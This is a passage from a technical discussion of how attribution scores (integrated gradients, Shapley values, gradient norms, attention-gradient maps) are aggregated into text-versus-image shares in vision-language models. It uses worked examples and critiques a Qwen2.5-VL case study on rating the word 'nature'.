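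This happens because the gradient with respect to a merged patch is the sum of the gradients of its parts. When the parts also move together along the path, as they do here, the merged patch's score is the sum of their scores. Merging therefore never changes a signed sum. It lowers absolute mass whenever it joins positive and negative scores, and never raises it. If a researcher adds up pixel scores within blocks, the image's absolute mass is largest when each pixel is its own block and smallest when one block covers the whole image, where it equals the absolute value of the signed sum. The ratio of net to absolute total also depends on how the input is divided. It rises from 0.4 to 1 when v₁ and v₂ merge, so it is only comparable between studies that divide their inputs in similar ways.

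The text's absolute mass depends on tokenization for the same reason. If "vehicle" were two tokens with scores of 5 and −2, the text's absolute mass would be 7 and its signed sum would still be 3. But the image usually has far more tokens, and so more opportunities for scores of opposite sign.

With Shapley values, how the image is divided can affect the scores even when none are negative, as the earlier example of a photograph in two halves showed. Integrated gradients does not have this problem. For example, the function F = t·v₁·v₂ equals 1 only if the word and both patches are present, and it becomes t·v² if the two patches are treated as one. The table below gives the text's score in both cases. If the output required the word and all 16 patches of an image, the text's Shapley value would be 1/17.

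| Method | Text score, two patches | Text score, one patch |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values, summed over patches | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients corresponds to Aumann–Shapley, a cost-sharing method from economics. Its scores are stable under merging, but they depend on inputs that are only partly present. Because it divides a product in proportion to the exponents, it gives the text less for t·v² than for t·v, although the two functions have the same output whenever t and v are 0 or 1. The Shapley value uses only those outputs, so it gives the text the same score for both functions. Someone who considers a half-dimmed patch meaningless may well prefer the Shapley value and accept that it depends on the number of patches. Parcalabescu and Frank match the number of patches to the length of the text, which makes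 this dependence similar across samples but doesn't remove it.

Dividing each modality's total by its number of tokens is another way to deal with unequal counts. Yao, Yu and colleagues (*Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, 2026) use a related correction when they train a method that traces a vision-language model's predictions back to its training examples. They scale each image region's activity by the region's size to make the result less sensitive to how the image is partitioned.

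For modality shares, however, averaging creates a new problem, because the mean describes a typical token and in most photographs a typical patch is background. In our example, the mean absolute score per token is 3 for the text and 3.5 for the image. Suppose the photograph also had 98 patches of blank wall, each scoring zero. The image's mean would fall to 0.07 and the text's share of the means would rise from 46% to 98%, although both of the image's totals would stay the same.

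### Accumulation of noise

Removing signs also turns random errors into apparent influence. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches and none of them affects the output, but each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ = 0.01. The average absolute value of such an error is σ√(2/π), or about 0.008, so the two totals behave very differently:

$$\text{absolute mass}\approx 1000\cdot\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 8,\qquad \text{standard deviation of the signed sum}=\sigma\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.32$$

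The image's signed sum has a mean of zero and will usually be between -0.6 and 0.6, but its absolute mass will be close to 8 every time. If the text's true score is 3, the text's share of the total absolute mass is about 27%, and the image appears to dominate an output it did not affect. Errors in a dozen word scores would add only about 0.1 to the text's absolute mass.

The gap widens as the number of patches grows. With 4,000 patches, the absolute mass of pure noise is 32, while the standard deviation of the signed sum only doubles, to 0.63. Two models that split the same photograph into different numbers of tokens can therefore differ in absolute mass even if they use the image to the same extent.

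Patches with large true scores contribute little to this bias, because a small error rarely changes the sign of a large score. The same error raises a patch's expected absolute score by 0.008 if the true score is 0, by 0.0017 if it is 0.01, and by less than 0.0001 if it is 0.03. So the problem is most serious when a few patches matter and hundreds don't, which is common in photographs.

Errors in real scores come from several sources and are not always independent. Shapley estimates vary from run to run because they rely on random subsets. Integrated gradients gives the same result each time for fixed settings, but irregular gradients along the path can leave small scores on irrelevant patches. Using too few steps can also push many scores in the same direction. If 1,000 scores were each too high by 0.01, the signed sum would be too high by 10. The completeness check would reveal that error,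 but absolute mass has no equivalent check.

If the errors are random, averaging scores over repeated runs before taking absolute values reduces the contribution of noise. With four independent runs, the standard deviation of each averaged score is 0.005, and the absolute mass of the 1,000 irrelevant patches falls from 8 to 4. If the researcher takes absolute values before averaging, the mass stays at 8 regardless of the number of runs. Repeated runs can also be used to estimate σ, since the difference between two independent scores for the same patch has a standard deviation of σ√2. A study can then report how much of the image's absolute mass would be expected from noise alone.

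The same distinction applies to averages over tokens and samples. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) scores the layers of a model by taking the absolute value for each token and then averaging. According to the paper, the result measures the magnitude of an effect, so a high score can reflect an effect in either direction. Averaging over more samples makes such a score more stable but doesn't move its noise component toward zero, because positive and negative noise can no longer cancel.

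### From embedding dimensions to one score per token

Gradient methods that work on embeddings face the same choice at an earlier stage, because each token starts out with one score per embedding dimension. Suppose a token has two dimensions, with scores of 5 and −4. Their sum is 1, their absolute sum is 9, and their norm is √(25 + 16), or about 6.4. (Many papers call the absolute sum the L1 norm and the square root of the summed squares the L2 norm. Here "norm" means the second unless stated otherwise.)

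The argument for the signed sum is stronger for embedding dimensions than for patches. A patch is a definite part of a photograph, so "the luggage lowered the logit by 3" is meaningful. A single embedding dimension usually has no such meaning, because it depends on the axes the network happens to use. If the axes are rotated and the next layer's weights undo the rotation, every coordinate changes but the network gives the same output for every text and image, so a good token score should not change either.

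The signed sum passes this test. Let d be the difference between a token's embedding and its baseline, and let g be the average gradient along the path. The score of dimension j is then dⱼgⱼ, and the sum over dimensions is the dot product d·g. If R is the rotation, the difference becomes Rd and the average gradient becomes Rg. The path is still a straight line. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix,

$$(Rd)\cdot(Rg)=d^{\mathsf T}R^{\mathsf T}R\,g=d^{\mathsf T}g=d\cdot g$$

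One example shows that the norm of the scores fails the test. If the differences are (1, 1) and the average gradients are (1, −1), the scores are 1 and −1, and their norm is 1.41. After a 45-degree clockwise rotation, the differences are (1.41, 0) and the gradients are (0, −1.41), so both scores and their norm are zero. The same token therefore has different scores in two networks with identical outputs, which violates implementation invariance. The absolute sum also fails the test, because it falls from 2 to 0.

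Some studies use the norm of the gradient without multiplying by the embedding. This norm does not change under rotation, which preserves a vector's length, but it does depend on the scale of the embeddings. If every embedding is doubled and the next layer compensates by halving its weights, the differences between embeddings double and the gradients halve.

| Token score | Original axes | After a 45° rotation | Original axes, embeddings doubled |
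|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum of dⱼgⱼ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute sum of dⱼgⱼ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Norm of dⱼgⱼ | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Norm of gⱼ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Scale is a particular problem when comparing modalities in a model such as LXMERT, whose words and image objects first pass through separate layers. Doubling the object vectors and compensating in the layer that receives them would halve the gradient norms of all the objects but not those of the words. The image's share would drop without any change in the model's behaviour.

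Still, a model can be sensitive to a token whose signed sum is zero. Suppose the output is the first coordinate minus the second, so that the gradient is (1, −1) everywhere. A word at (1, 1) and a baseline at (0, 0) both give an output of 0, so the word's signed sum is 0. Replacing the word with one at (1, 0) would raise the output to 1. The gradient norm of 1.41 reflects this sensitivity, while the signed sum shows only that the original word has the same effect as the baseline. This is a good reason to use gradient norms to find the tokens to which a model is most sensitive, especially if the choice of baseline is hard to defend.

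The noise argument also applies to dimensions. If a token has 3,584 dimensions and each score is pure noise with standard deviation σ, the sum of the scores has a standard deviation of about 60σ, and the absolute value of that sum averages 48σ. The norm of the scores is about 60σ, and the sum of their absolute values is about 2,860σ. Taking the absolute value of each dimension's score is therefore far worse than summing the dimensions first and then removing the sign, as Jiang and colleagues do.

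### Experiments with text classifiers

Despite these arguments, norms did better than signed sums or means in several early experiments on text. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared the mean over embedding dimensions with the norm. It used three tasks: classifying the logical relation between two sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. It also used three architectures: a convolutional network, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text in order) and BERT, a transformer.

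One of their tests masked words in order of their scores, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and measured the area under the performance curve. A lower area means that performance dropped sooner, so the highest-scored words mattered more. The results below are for BERT with gradient times input, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Mean over dimensions | Norm | Random scores |
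|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 56.98 | 37.05 | 56.05 |
| Film reviews | 64.47 | 50.22 | 49.26 |
| Tweets | 55.52 | 37.04 | 56.45 |

The mean was no better than random scores on any of the three tasks. The norm was much better than random on the two tasks with short texts, but not on film reviews, which averaged over 800 tokens. The norm also agreed better with the words people marked as important. On sentence pairs, the average precision was 0.624 for the norm, 0.356 for the mean and 0.297 for random scores. The mean did better in a few cases. For the convolutional network, for example, the mean of gradient times input predicted the model's confidence better than the norm did.

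The mean ranks tokens exactly as the signed sum does, because every token has the same number of dimensions and dividing by that number cannot change the order. Any information the mean loses must therefore be lost when positive and negative values cancel, not, as Atanasova and colleagues suspect, because averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. Their results for the plain gradient, without multiplication by the input, are harder to interpret. On sentence pairs the mean and the norm scored almost the same, 37.98 and 38.01. This may be because the gradients were already absolute values when the researchers averaged them, which would make the mean in effect an L1 norm.

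Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran a cleaner test by adding artificial tokens to movie reviews and to Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, then setting the labels by a simple rule based on those tokens. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the token counted only if a second one was also present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. Models trained on this data were at least 99.7% accurate on test examples that contained the artificial tokens, while models trained on the original data were right only half the time. The first group of models must therefore have relied on the added tokens.

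A good method should rank the planted tokens at the top. With BERT, the norm of the gradient did this with a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 across the nine combinations of dataset and rule, and the L1 and L2 norms did equally well. The mean of the same gradient reached only 0.34 to 0.46. On the toxicity data, a developer would have found all the planted tokens within the first one or two positions on average using the norm, but would have had to read down to between the 43rd and 74th position using the mean. Both scores start from the same gradient, so the difference comes entirely from how the dimensions are combined.

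With the LSTM, by contrast, the gradient norm had a precision of only about 0.5 on six of the nine combinations. The signed dot product of gradient and embedding identified the single-token rule perfectly on all three datasets and had a precision of 0.81 to 0.92 for ordered pairs. With BERT, the precision of the same dot product was only 0.29 to 0.59. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because of its residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Their results come from one training run per model.

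They also respond to the objection that a norm is unsuitable because it cannot be negative. They argue that a debugging method needs to find the tokens the model relies on, and that the norm was the most useful method for this with BERT. The response is convincing for their purpose, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know which class a token supports. In one of their examples from a BERT sentiment classifier, the gradient norm gives the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word in the sentence, while gradient times input gives it the lowest. A developer checking whether the model associates the actor's name with a particular sentiment would not know which score to believe.

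### Newer evidence on norms and signs

Later work suggests that the advantage of norms depends on the model. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which the model had to choose between singular and plural verb forms. They attributed the difference between the two forms' logits and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scored tokens.

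| Model | Gradient norm | Gradient × input, signed | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

The norm does clearly better on BERT and GPT-2 but worse on Llama, where neither method does much better than chance. Llama is the closest of the three to the language models in current vision-language systems. The comparison slightly favours the norm, because Arras and colleagues tried both the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm and reported the better of the two. The two methods also differ in more than aggregation, since only the other one multiplies by the embedding.

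Results for a third method in the same study, AttnLRP, show that signed scores can rank tokens well. AttnLRP passes the logit back through the network layer by layer and gives each token a signed score. Arras and colleagues show that this amounts to gradient times input with modified gradients. AttnLRP found the subject in 77.5% of cases on BERT base, the same as the norm, and in 88.4% on the smaller Llama model. The weak results of ordinary gradient times input may therefore have more to do with the gradients than with adding up the dimensions.

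Once each token has a single score, one must still decide whether to keep its sign. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, tested this choice with versions of the transformer RoBERTa trained on partly masked texts, so that masked inputs would resemble the training data. They masked the highest-scored tokens in steps, recalculated the scores after each step, and compared the fall in performance with the fall from masking random tokens. On the resulting scale, 0% means the scores did no better than random masking, and 100% means performance dropped at once to the level of a fully masked text.

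| Token score | Film reviews, signed | Film reviews, absolute | Synthetic reasoning task, signed | Synthetic reasoning task, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 105.6% | 45.3% | 136.3% | 98.3% |
| Gradient × input | −12.2% | 23.5% | 65.7% | 92.0% |
| Masking one token at a time | 171.3% | 54.9% | 136.0% | 96.3% |

Keeping the signs helped integrated gradients and one-at-a-time masking, and hurt gradient times input. Madsen and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair. A signed ranking puts the tokens that support the prediction first, so masking them can flip the model to the opposite label and produce a figure above 100%. An absolute ranking mixes supporting and opposing tokens, and masking the opposing ones strengthens the prediction, so the test favors signed rankings by design. Madsen and colleagues add that papers often omit which variant they used, and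 that readers may have to check the code.

Arras and colleagues also checked whether the subject's tokens had positive scores and all other tokens had zero or negative ones. Gradient times input met this condition for 50% to 61% of tokens, compared with 50% for random scores. The methods that pass the logit back through the network did worse than random. They conclude that the condition is wrong, because words outside the subject can have positive scores too. A positive sign means that the token raised the output according to the method, and is poor evidence that a person would consider the token relevant.

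The results of any one of these experiments may not generalise. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) retrained models after masking the highest-scored words and found that the best method depended on both the model and the task. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients was the best method on one set of film reviews and the worst on all the synthetic reasoning tasks.

None of these studies included images, and they mostly tested how well a method ranks the tokens within a text. A method that ranks tokens well may still get the modality shares wrong. Multiplying every image token's score by ten would leave the patches in the same order but make the image's total ten times as large. Totals are comparable only if the scores are on a common scale. Signed sums have such a scale because they add up to a change in the output, while norms have no such link to the output.

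Recent papers choose how to summarize scores according to their purpose. *ABLE* (2026), which represents language models by their attributions in order to compare them, takes the signed dot product of each question token's embedding and gradient. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty, ranks tokens by the norm of their scores over embedding dimensions. It checks the calculation by comparing the signed sum of all the same scores with the actual difference in the measure, and states that the norms are not expected to add up to that difference. In a study of text and images, the same approach would mean using norms to decide which patches to inspect, and signed sums within each token for any figure that compares the two modalities.

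## Integrated gradients in Qwen2.5-VL when it rates the word "nature"

Jiang and colleagues applied their procedure, with signed sums inside each token and absolute mass across tokens, to one word, "nature". They asked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to rate how concrete the word is from 1 to 5. People had rated it 2.92 on average. The model answered 3 when the prompt came with a plain white image or random noise, and 5 when it came with a photograph. The image's share of absolute mass was also higher with the photographs, and they take this to suggest that the model relied more on the image.

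### Photographs and ratings of words

The case study illustrates a wider finding that images can change a model's ratings even when the task does not need them. Concreteness is a property of the word itself, so a picture beside it should not change the rating. Jiang and colleagues gave five vision-language models photographs matching each word, from Wikimedia Commons and from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without an image, Qwen2.5-VL rates concrete words too low on average and abstract words too high, and the photographs raise both ratings. With ImageNet photographs, its root-mean-square error fell from 1.136 to 0.821 on concrete words but rose from 0.765 to 1.069 on abstract ones. Fifty people who rated how easily 500 words call up a mental image also gave higher ratings beside a photograph than beside a white image. Their error rose only from 1.15 to 1.20 on a seven-point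 scale, while the model's rose from 1.42 to 1.76 on the same words.

### From the prompt to an image share

The attribution explains the logit of the first token the model predicts for its answer. The prompt asks for a floating-point number, so a "3" could be the start of "3.5". In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues read the number from the whole answer and average it over five prompts, but in the case study they use one prompt and calculate the error from the first token alone.

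The baseline keeps the input's layout but replaces the user's text with padding tokens and the picture with a black image. The template is unchanged, including the special tokens that mark where each turn of the conversation begins and ends. The attention mask, which determines the positions the model can attend to, is also unchanged, so the model processes the padding like ordinary text instead of ignoring it as it normally would. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to such baselines because models that generate text one token at a time never learn to treat padding as missing information.

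The image baseline is also slightly ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues describe it as black "in normalized pixel space". Image processors usually subtract an average colour from every pixel, so an all-zero image in that space would be mid-grey.

They computed the scores with the layer version of integrated gradients in Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods. Captum runs the model on the actual input and on the baseline, and for each run it records the activations of a chosen layer, here the first transformer block of the language model. It then applies integrated gradients between the two sets of activations.

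Jiang and colleagues used 8 steps, compared with Captum's default of 50. The result may still be fairly accurate, because Captum's default method, Gauss–Legendre quadrature, spaces the points unevenly and with 8 points is exact whenever the gradient along the path is a polynomial of degree 15 or less. In the worked example with the car and the luggage, it gives scores that sum to exactly 4, while 8 evenly spaced points at the ends of the intervals give 4.25. But the gradient of a deep network can change abruptly along the path, which can make 8 points too few. Captum can report the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output, but Jiang and colleagues do not give it, so readers cannot tell whether 8 steps were enough.

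With t for a token and k for an embedding dimension, the image share is

$$\mathrm{IG}_t=\sum_k \mathrm{IG}_{t,k},\qquad \text{image share}=\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{image}}|\mathrm{IG}_t|}{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}|\mathrm{IG}_t|+\sum_{t\in\text{image}}|\mathrm{IG}_t|}$$

The last column of the table follows from the shares and shows the image's absolute mass relative to that of the text.

| Image | Predicted token | Absolute error | Image share | Image mass per 100 units of text mass |
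|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3 | 0.08 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Noise | 3 | 0.08 | 4.5% | 4.7 |
| ImageNet photograph | 5 | 2.08 | 7.8% | 8.5 |
| Wikimedia photograph | 5 | 2.08 | 9.9% | 11.0 |

Jiang and colleagues note that the token scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Apart from the step error, this holds for the signed scores, but not for the shares in the table. An image share of 9.9% is compatible with almost any net effect. Suppose the absolute scores total 100, the image's scores are all positive, and the text's scores sum to +47 and −43.1. The image would then supply 9.9 of a net total of 13.8, or 72%. If the image's scores were all negative, the image would have lowered the logit of "5". Publishing the two signed sums for each image, along with the logits at the input and the baseline, would rule out most of these possibilities and give the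 completeness error.

### The change in the answer

The model's answers are better evidence of the image's influence than the shares are. With the same prompt, the highest-scoring token changed from "3" to "5" when a photograph replaced the white image, so the photograph must have caused the change. Attribution was needed only to estimate how much of the logit came from the photograph, and from which parts of it.

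The shares are hard to interpret here because they assign more than 90% of the mass to the text, even though the photograph decided the answer. The baseline probably explains much of this. When padding replaces the question, the model no longer has a request for a number or a scale from 1 to 5. Restoring the question may greatly raise the logits of all five digits, and integrated gradients attributes that rise to the text. The image may contribute much less to the logit of "5" and still determine which digit has the highest logit.

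The scores in the table also explain different outputs, the logit of "3" for the white image and the noise and the logit of "5" for the photographs. A fairer comparison would explain both logits for all four images, which takes eight attributions instead of four. Subtracting the signed scores for "3" from those for "5" would show which inputs favoured one digit over the other. Two invented models illustrate the difference. In both, the logits of the two digits are equal at the baseline, and the photograph has a 10% share of the logit of "5".

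| | Scores for "5" (text, image) | Scores for "3" (text, image) | "5" minus "3" (text, image) | Image share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9, 1 | 8, 1 | 1, 0 | 0% |
| Model B | 9, 1 | 9, 0 | 0, 1 | 100% |

In model A, the photograph raises both logits equally and so doesn't affect the choice, while in model B it accounts for the whole choice. The published shares can't distinguish the two models.

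A figure that needs no gradients would also help. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compares the log-probability of an answer given the actual image with its log-probability given an image that holds no useful information:

$$\log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{image},\text{question})-\log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{blank image},\text{question})$$

For "nature", this would show how much each photograph raised the probability of "5" and lowered that of "3". It would also show whether "5" was only slightly less probable than "3" with the white image, in which case even a small effect of the photograph could have changed the answer.

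### The first block's input or its output

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* separates primary attribution, which scores input features, from layer attribution, which scores the neurons inside a layer. Layer attribution can score either the layer's input or its output, and Captum scores the output unless the user sets `attribute_to_layer_input` to true. Jiang and colleagues do not mention this option. Their formula takes gradients with respect to token embeddings, which are the input to the first block. If they kept the default, the scores instead belong to the vectors that leave that block, after attention has moved information between tokens once.

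The choice can change the shares. For example, let v be an image token and t a text token that comes after it, both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The first block leaves v unchanged and changes t to t + 0.5v. The rest of the model computes 3 times the resulting image vector plus 2 times the resulting text vector.

| Scores taken at | Image token | Text token | Sum | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
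| The block's input | 4 | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| The block's output | 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% |

Both sets of scores are complete, but the second attributes information from the image to the text token. In language models like Qwen2.5-VL's, each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. If the image comes before the question, as it usually does, information can flow from the image to the question but not back. Scores taken at the block's output would then understate the image's share.

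The problem gets worse at deeper layers. The next token's logit depends on the final block's output only at the last position. Scores computed on that output are zero for every image token, so the image share would be 0% for any photograph.

The template tokens' scores would show which option was used. Their embeddings are the same in the input and the baseline, so at the block's input they all score exactly zero. At its output, the template tokens that follow the image and the question can have non-zero scores, because attention has given them different content for the input and the baseline. These include the last token before the answer, which the prediction depends on directly. Any attribution they receive counts toward the text side, or toward neither side if the researchers leave them out. Jiang and colleagues do not specify how they counted these tokens.

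How much information a single block moves is uncertain, and the evidence comes from other models and other measures. *LIG* (2026) applied integrated gradients separately to each layer of a text transformer and found that, near the input, contributions came mostly from the token itself and its neighbours. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026), vision-language models kept over 90% of their average performance on six tasks when image features were missing from the first six layers. Both results suggest that little important information moves from image to text in the first block. However, *Process then Retrieve* (2026) attributes 40% to 60% of the change in text tokens to attention throughout most layers of Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller predecessor of the case-study model. That figure includes information from other text as well as from the image. Running the attribution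 for "nature" once with each setting would measure the effect directly.

If the default was used, the true image shares are probably somewhat higher than the published ones. That alone would not explain why the share rises from one image to the next.

### Other reasons for a rising share

The white image's share of 0.2% may reflect its similarity to the baseline, a black image. Both images are uniform, and the encoder may well produce similar vectors for them. In that case, the white image would get a share near zero however the model uses it. The white image does affect the model's ratings in general, since it raised the error over all 2,082 words more than noise did.

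The noise image supports the suspicion that the share partly measures how far an image is from a blank one. Replacing white with noise multiplied the share by more than 20, from 0.2% to 4.5%, but left the answer at 3, while replacing noise with the ImageNet photograph less than doubled the share but raised the answer to 5. Reporting the average distance between the image tokens' vectors and their baseline values for each of the four images would show how much of the rise in the share comes from this distance.

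A better comparison would be the fifth kind of image in Jiang and colleagues' main experiment. They shuffled the ImageNet photographs so that each word came with a photograph retrieved for a different word. A shuffled photograph is probably about as far from black as a matching one. If the shuffled photograph for "nature" received a share of about 8% and the answer stayed at 3, the share would do little to explain why the matching photographs raised the rating.

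A modality's share can also rise because the other modality's mass falls. Even if the image's own mass stayed the same, its share would rise from 4.5% to 9.9% if the text's mass fell by 57%, and from 4.5% to 7.8% if it fell by 44%. Such falls are plausible, since the explained logit is different and the text's mass depends on how its positive and negative scores are spread over tokens. The rise from 0.2% to 9.9% would require a fall of 98%, so the image's own mass almost certainly increased between the white image and the Wikimedia photograph. The absolute totals for image and text would show how much each changed, and Jiang and colleagues must have had them to calculate the shares.

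Jiang and colleagues also don't give the sizes of the white image, the noise or the photographs, so the number of image tokens, which grows with image size, is unknown. Every token adds absolute mass through the error in its score. Resizing all four images to the same dimensions would remove any difference in token count.

All the figures come from one word, one prompt and one image of each kind. The researchers had up to five photographs per word from each source and five versions of the prompt, so they could have reported a range even for "nature". Computing attributions for every word would also be feasible. *GrAInS* reports that computing integrated gradients and building steering vectors from them took about 302 seconds for 50 image-text samples on one graphics card. At that rate, about 6 seconds per sample, four images for each of the 2,082 words would take about 14 hours.

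A larger sample should include concrete words, for which photographs usually improve the model's ratings. If the image share rises just as much for those words, a higher share does not indicate worse ratings. It would show at most that the model uses the photographs.

### The evidence from hidden states

Jiang and colleagues call the attribution a case study and use it only to illustrate how more influence from the image can accompany a larger error in a single prediction. Their broader evidence about the model's internals comes from two analyses of hidden states, the vectors that represent the tokens in each layer.

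The first method is probing. For each layer of Qwen2.5-VL, they trained a simple regression model to predict the human ratings from the hidden states, then tested it on words not used in training. If the predictions are accurate, the layer contains information about concreteness in an easily readable form. Predictions from the text tokens were about as accurate with a white image or noise as with no image, but less accurate with photographs. Predictions from the image tokens were poor throughout.

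The second is canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of dimensions that vary together in two sets of vectors. Jiang and colleagues compared the final layer's states with and without an image, after reducing each set to 10 dimensions. The correlations were high for white images and noise but much lower for photographs, where the last few were close to zero.

Both analyses cover the whole set of words, which makes them stronger evidence than the attribution. They show that photographs change the model's internal representations and that blank or random images mostly do not. However, this change does not show that the model relies on the photographs. On the concreteness task, photographs made the ratings harder to recover from the hidden states, yet Qwen2.5-VL's overall error fell from 0.984 without an image to 0.943 with ImageNet photographs. The model can evidently produce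 better ratings even when a simple regression recovers less information about those ratings from its hidden states.

Jiang and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt warning that the image might be irrelevant and asking the model to judge the word alone. Across five wordings of this sentence, the average error with ImageNet photographs fell by 0.11 points on abstract words and rose by 0.23 on concrete ones. They report no attributions for these prompts, but such attributions could test whether the image share measures reliance. If it does, the share should fall when the instruction makes the model disregard the photograph.

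### Attribution between two fixed answers

*GrAInS* avoids the problem of a changing target by using integrated gradients to explain the difference between the log-probabilities of two fixed answers, one that people prefer and one that they don't. It applies this method to Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and Gemma 3. For single-token answers such as "5" and "3", the difference in log-probabilities equals the difference in logits, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from both. A token gets a positive score if it favoured the preferred answer and a negative score if it favoured the other one.

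The method keeps the signs of the scores when it sums them within each token. It then selects the 20 most positive and the 20 most negative tokens from the text and image combined. It replaces each group with the baseline and records how the hidden states change. It uses these changes to build a vector for each layer, then adds the vectors to the model's hidden states during later use to steer it towards preferred answers.

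It uses only 5 integration steps for Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA and 10 for Gemma 3. The small number of steps matters less here than in the "nature" example, because the method needs only the tokens at the two ends of the ranking, not accurate totals. The steering results indirectly test whether the method finds useful tokens. The figures below show how often each model gave a higher probability to the preferred answer on SPA-VL, a set of safety questions about images.

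| Tokens used | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.24% | 53.21% |
| Image tokens only | 46.47% | 56.29% |
| Text tokens only | 44.30% | 56.42% |
| Both, ranked together | 48.35% | 58.90% |

Ranking text and image tokens together worked best for both models, so each modality seems to contain useful tokens that the other lacks. But the comparison doesn't show that the scores divide influence correctly between text and image, because a ranking biased towards one modality could still include enough useful tokens from both.

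*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) reports a bias of this kind in a different family of methods, which track what each token passes on through attention, when they are applied directly to text and images together. The paper's method, VTRACE, therefore subtracts the average contribution of a token's modality before scoring the token, and calibrates the image and text scores before ranking them together. This makes tokens easier to rank across modalities, but it also removes what the image tokens have in common, which a modality share would need to include.

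## Relevance maps built from attention and gradients

Each attention head in a transformer computes a table of weights that determine how much each position takes in from the others. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combine these tables with their gradients, layer by layer, to get one relevance score per word and image region. They designed the method for models with two modalities, including LXMERT.

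### Attention weights and their gradients

An attention weight doesn't reveal what a token's vector does to the output. A head could put half its weight on the luggage and raise the logit of "SUV", lower it or leave it unchanged. Chefer and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the gradient of the explained output with respect to it. They then set negative products to zero and average over the H heads of the layer:

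$$\bar A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl(\nabla A_h\odot A_h\bigr)^+$$

Here ∇A_h is the table of gradients for head h, ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry, and the plus sign removes negative entries.

As a simple example, suppose a model with one layer and two heads computes its answer from a special answer token, and the logit of "SUV" is the sum of the two heads' contributions to that token.

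| | Answer token | "vehicle" | Car patch | Luggage patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1: weight × gradient | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Head 2: weight × gradient | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |
| Sum of both heads | 0 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

The sums are 3, 4 and −3, as in the earlier worked example, and add up to the logit of 4. In the last row, the luggage has a positive score even though it lowers the logit by 3, because head 2's contribution of −5 becomes zero before the average, while head 1's contribution of 2 is kept.

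A patch that lowers the logit in every head would score zero, the same as a patch of blank wall, so the map can't show evidence against an answer. To find such evidence, a user would have to compute the map for a competing answer, such as "van", and check whether the luggage supports it.

The scores also no longer add up to the output, which is a logit of 4. They total 4.5, or 9 if we undo the average over two heads. The 9 is 5 more than the logit because the method removed a contribution of −5.

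Other ways of combining the same six products give different results:

| Treatment of signs | "vehicle" | Car | Luggage | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep signs | 1.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 75% |
| Remove negatives, then average (Chefer and colleagues) | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Average, then remove negatives | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 43% |
| Average, then take absolute values | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Take absolute values, then average | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 21% |

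Taking absolute values at the end shows the luggage at its net strength but hides that it counts against the answer. Taking them inside each head ranks the luggage as the most important of the three, because its positive and negative effects no longer cancel.

### Carrying relevance through the layers

By the time a token reaches the later layers, it has already absorbed information from others. Chefer and colleagues keep track of this in a table R, in which each row belongs to a receiving token and each column to a source. R starts as the identity matrix, since each token at first contains only itself. Each self-attention layer then updates it:

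$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A\,R$$

The first R accounts for the residual connection. The second term adds the relevance that the token's sources accumulated in earlier layers. Suppose the word "vehicle" received 0.4 from the car patch in a previous layer. The answer token now receives 1.5 from the word, so the car's score rises from 2 to 2 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 2.6. The word's own score still includes the full 1.5, although part of what it passed on came from the car.

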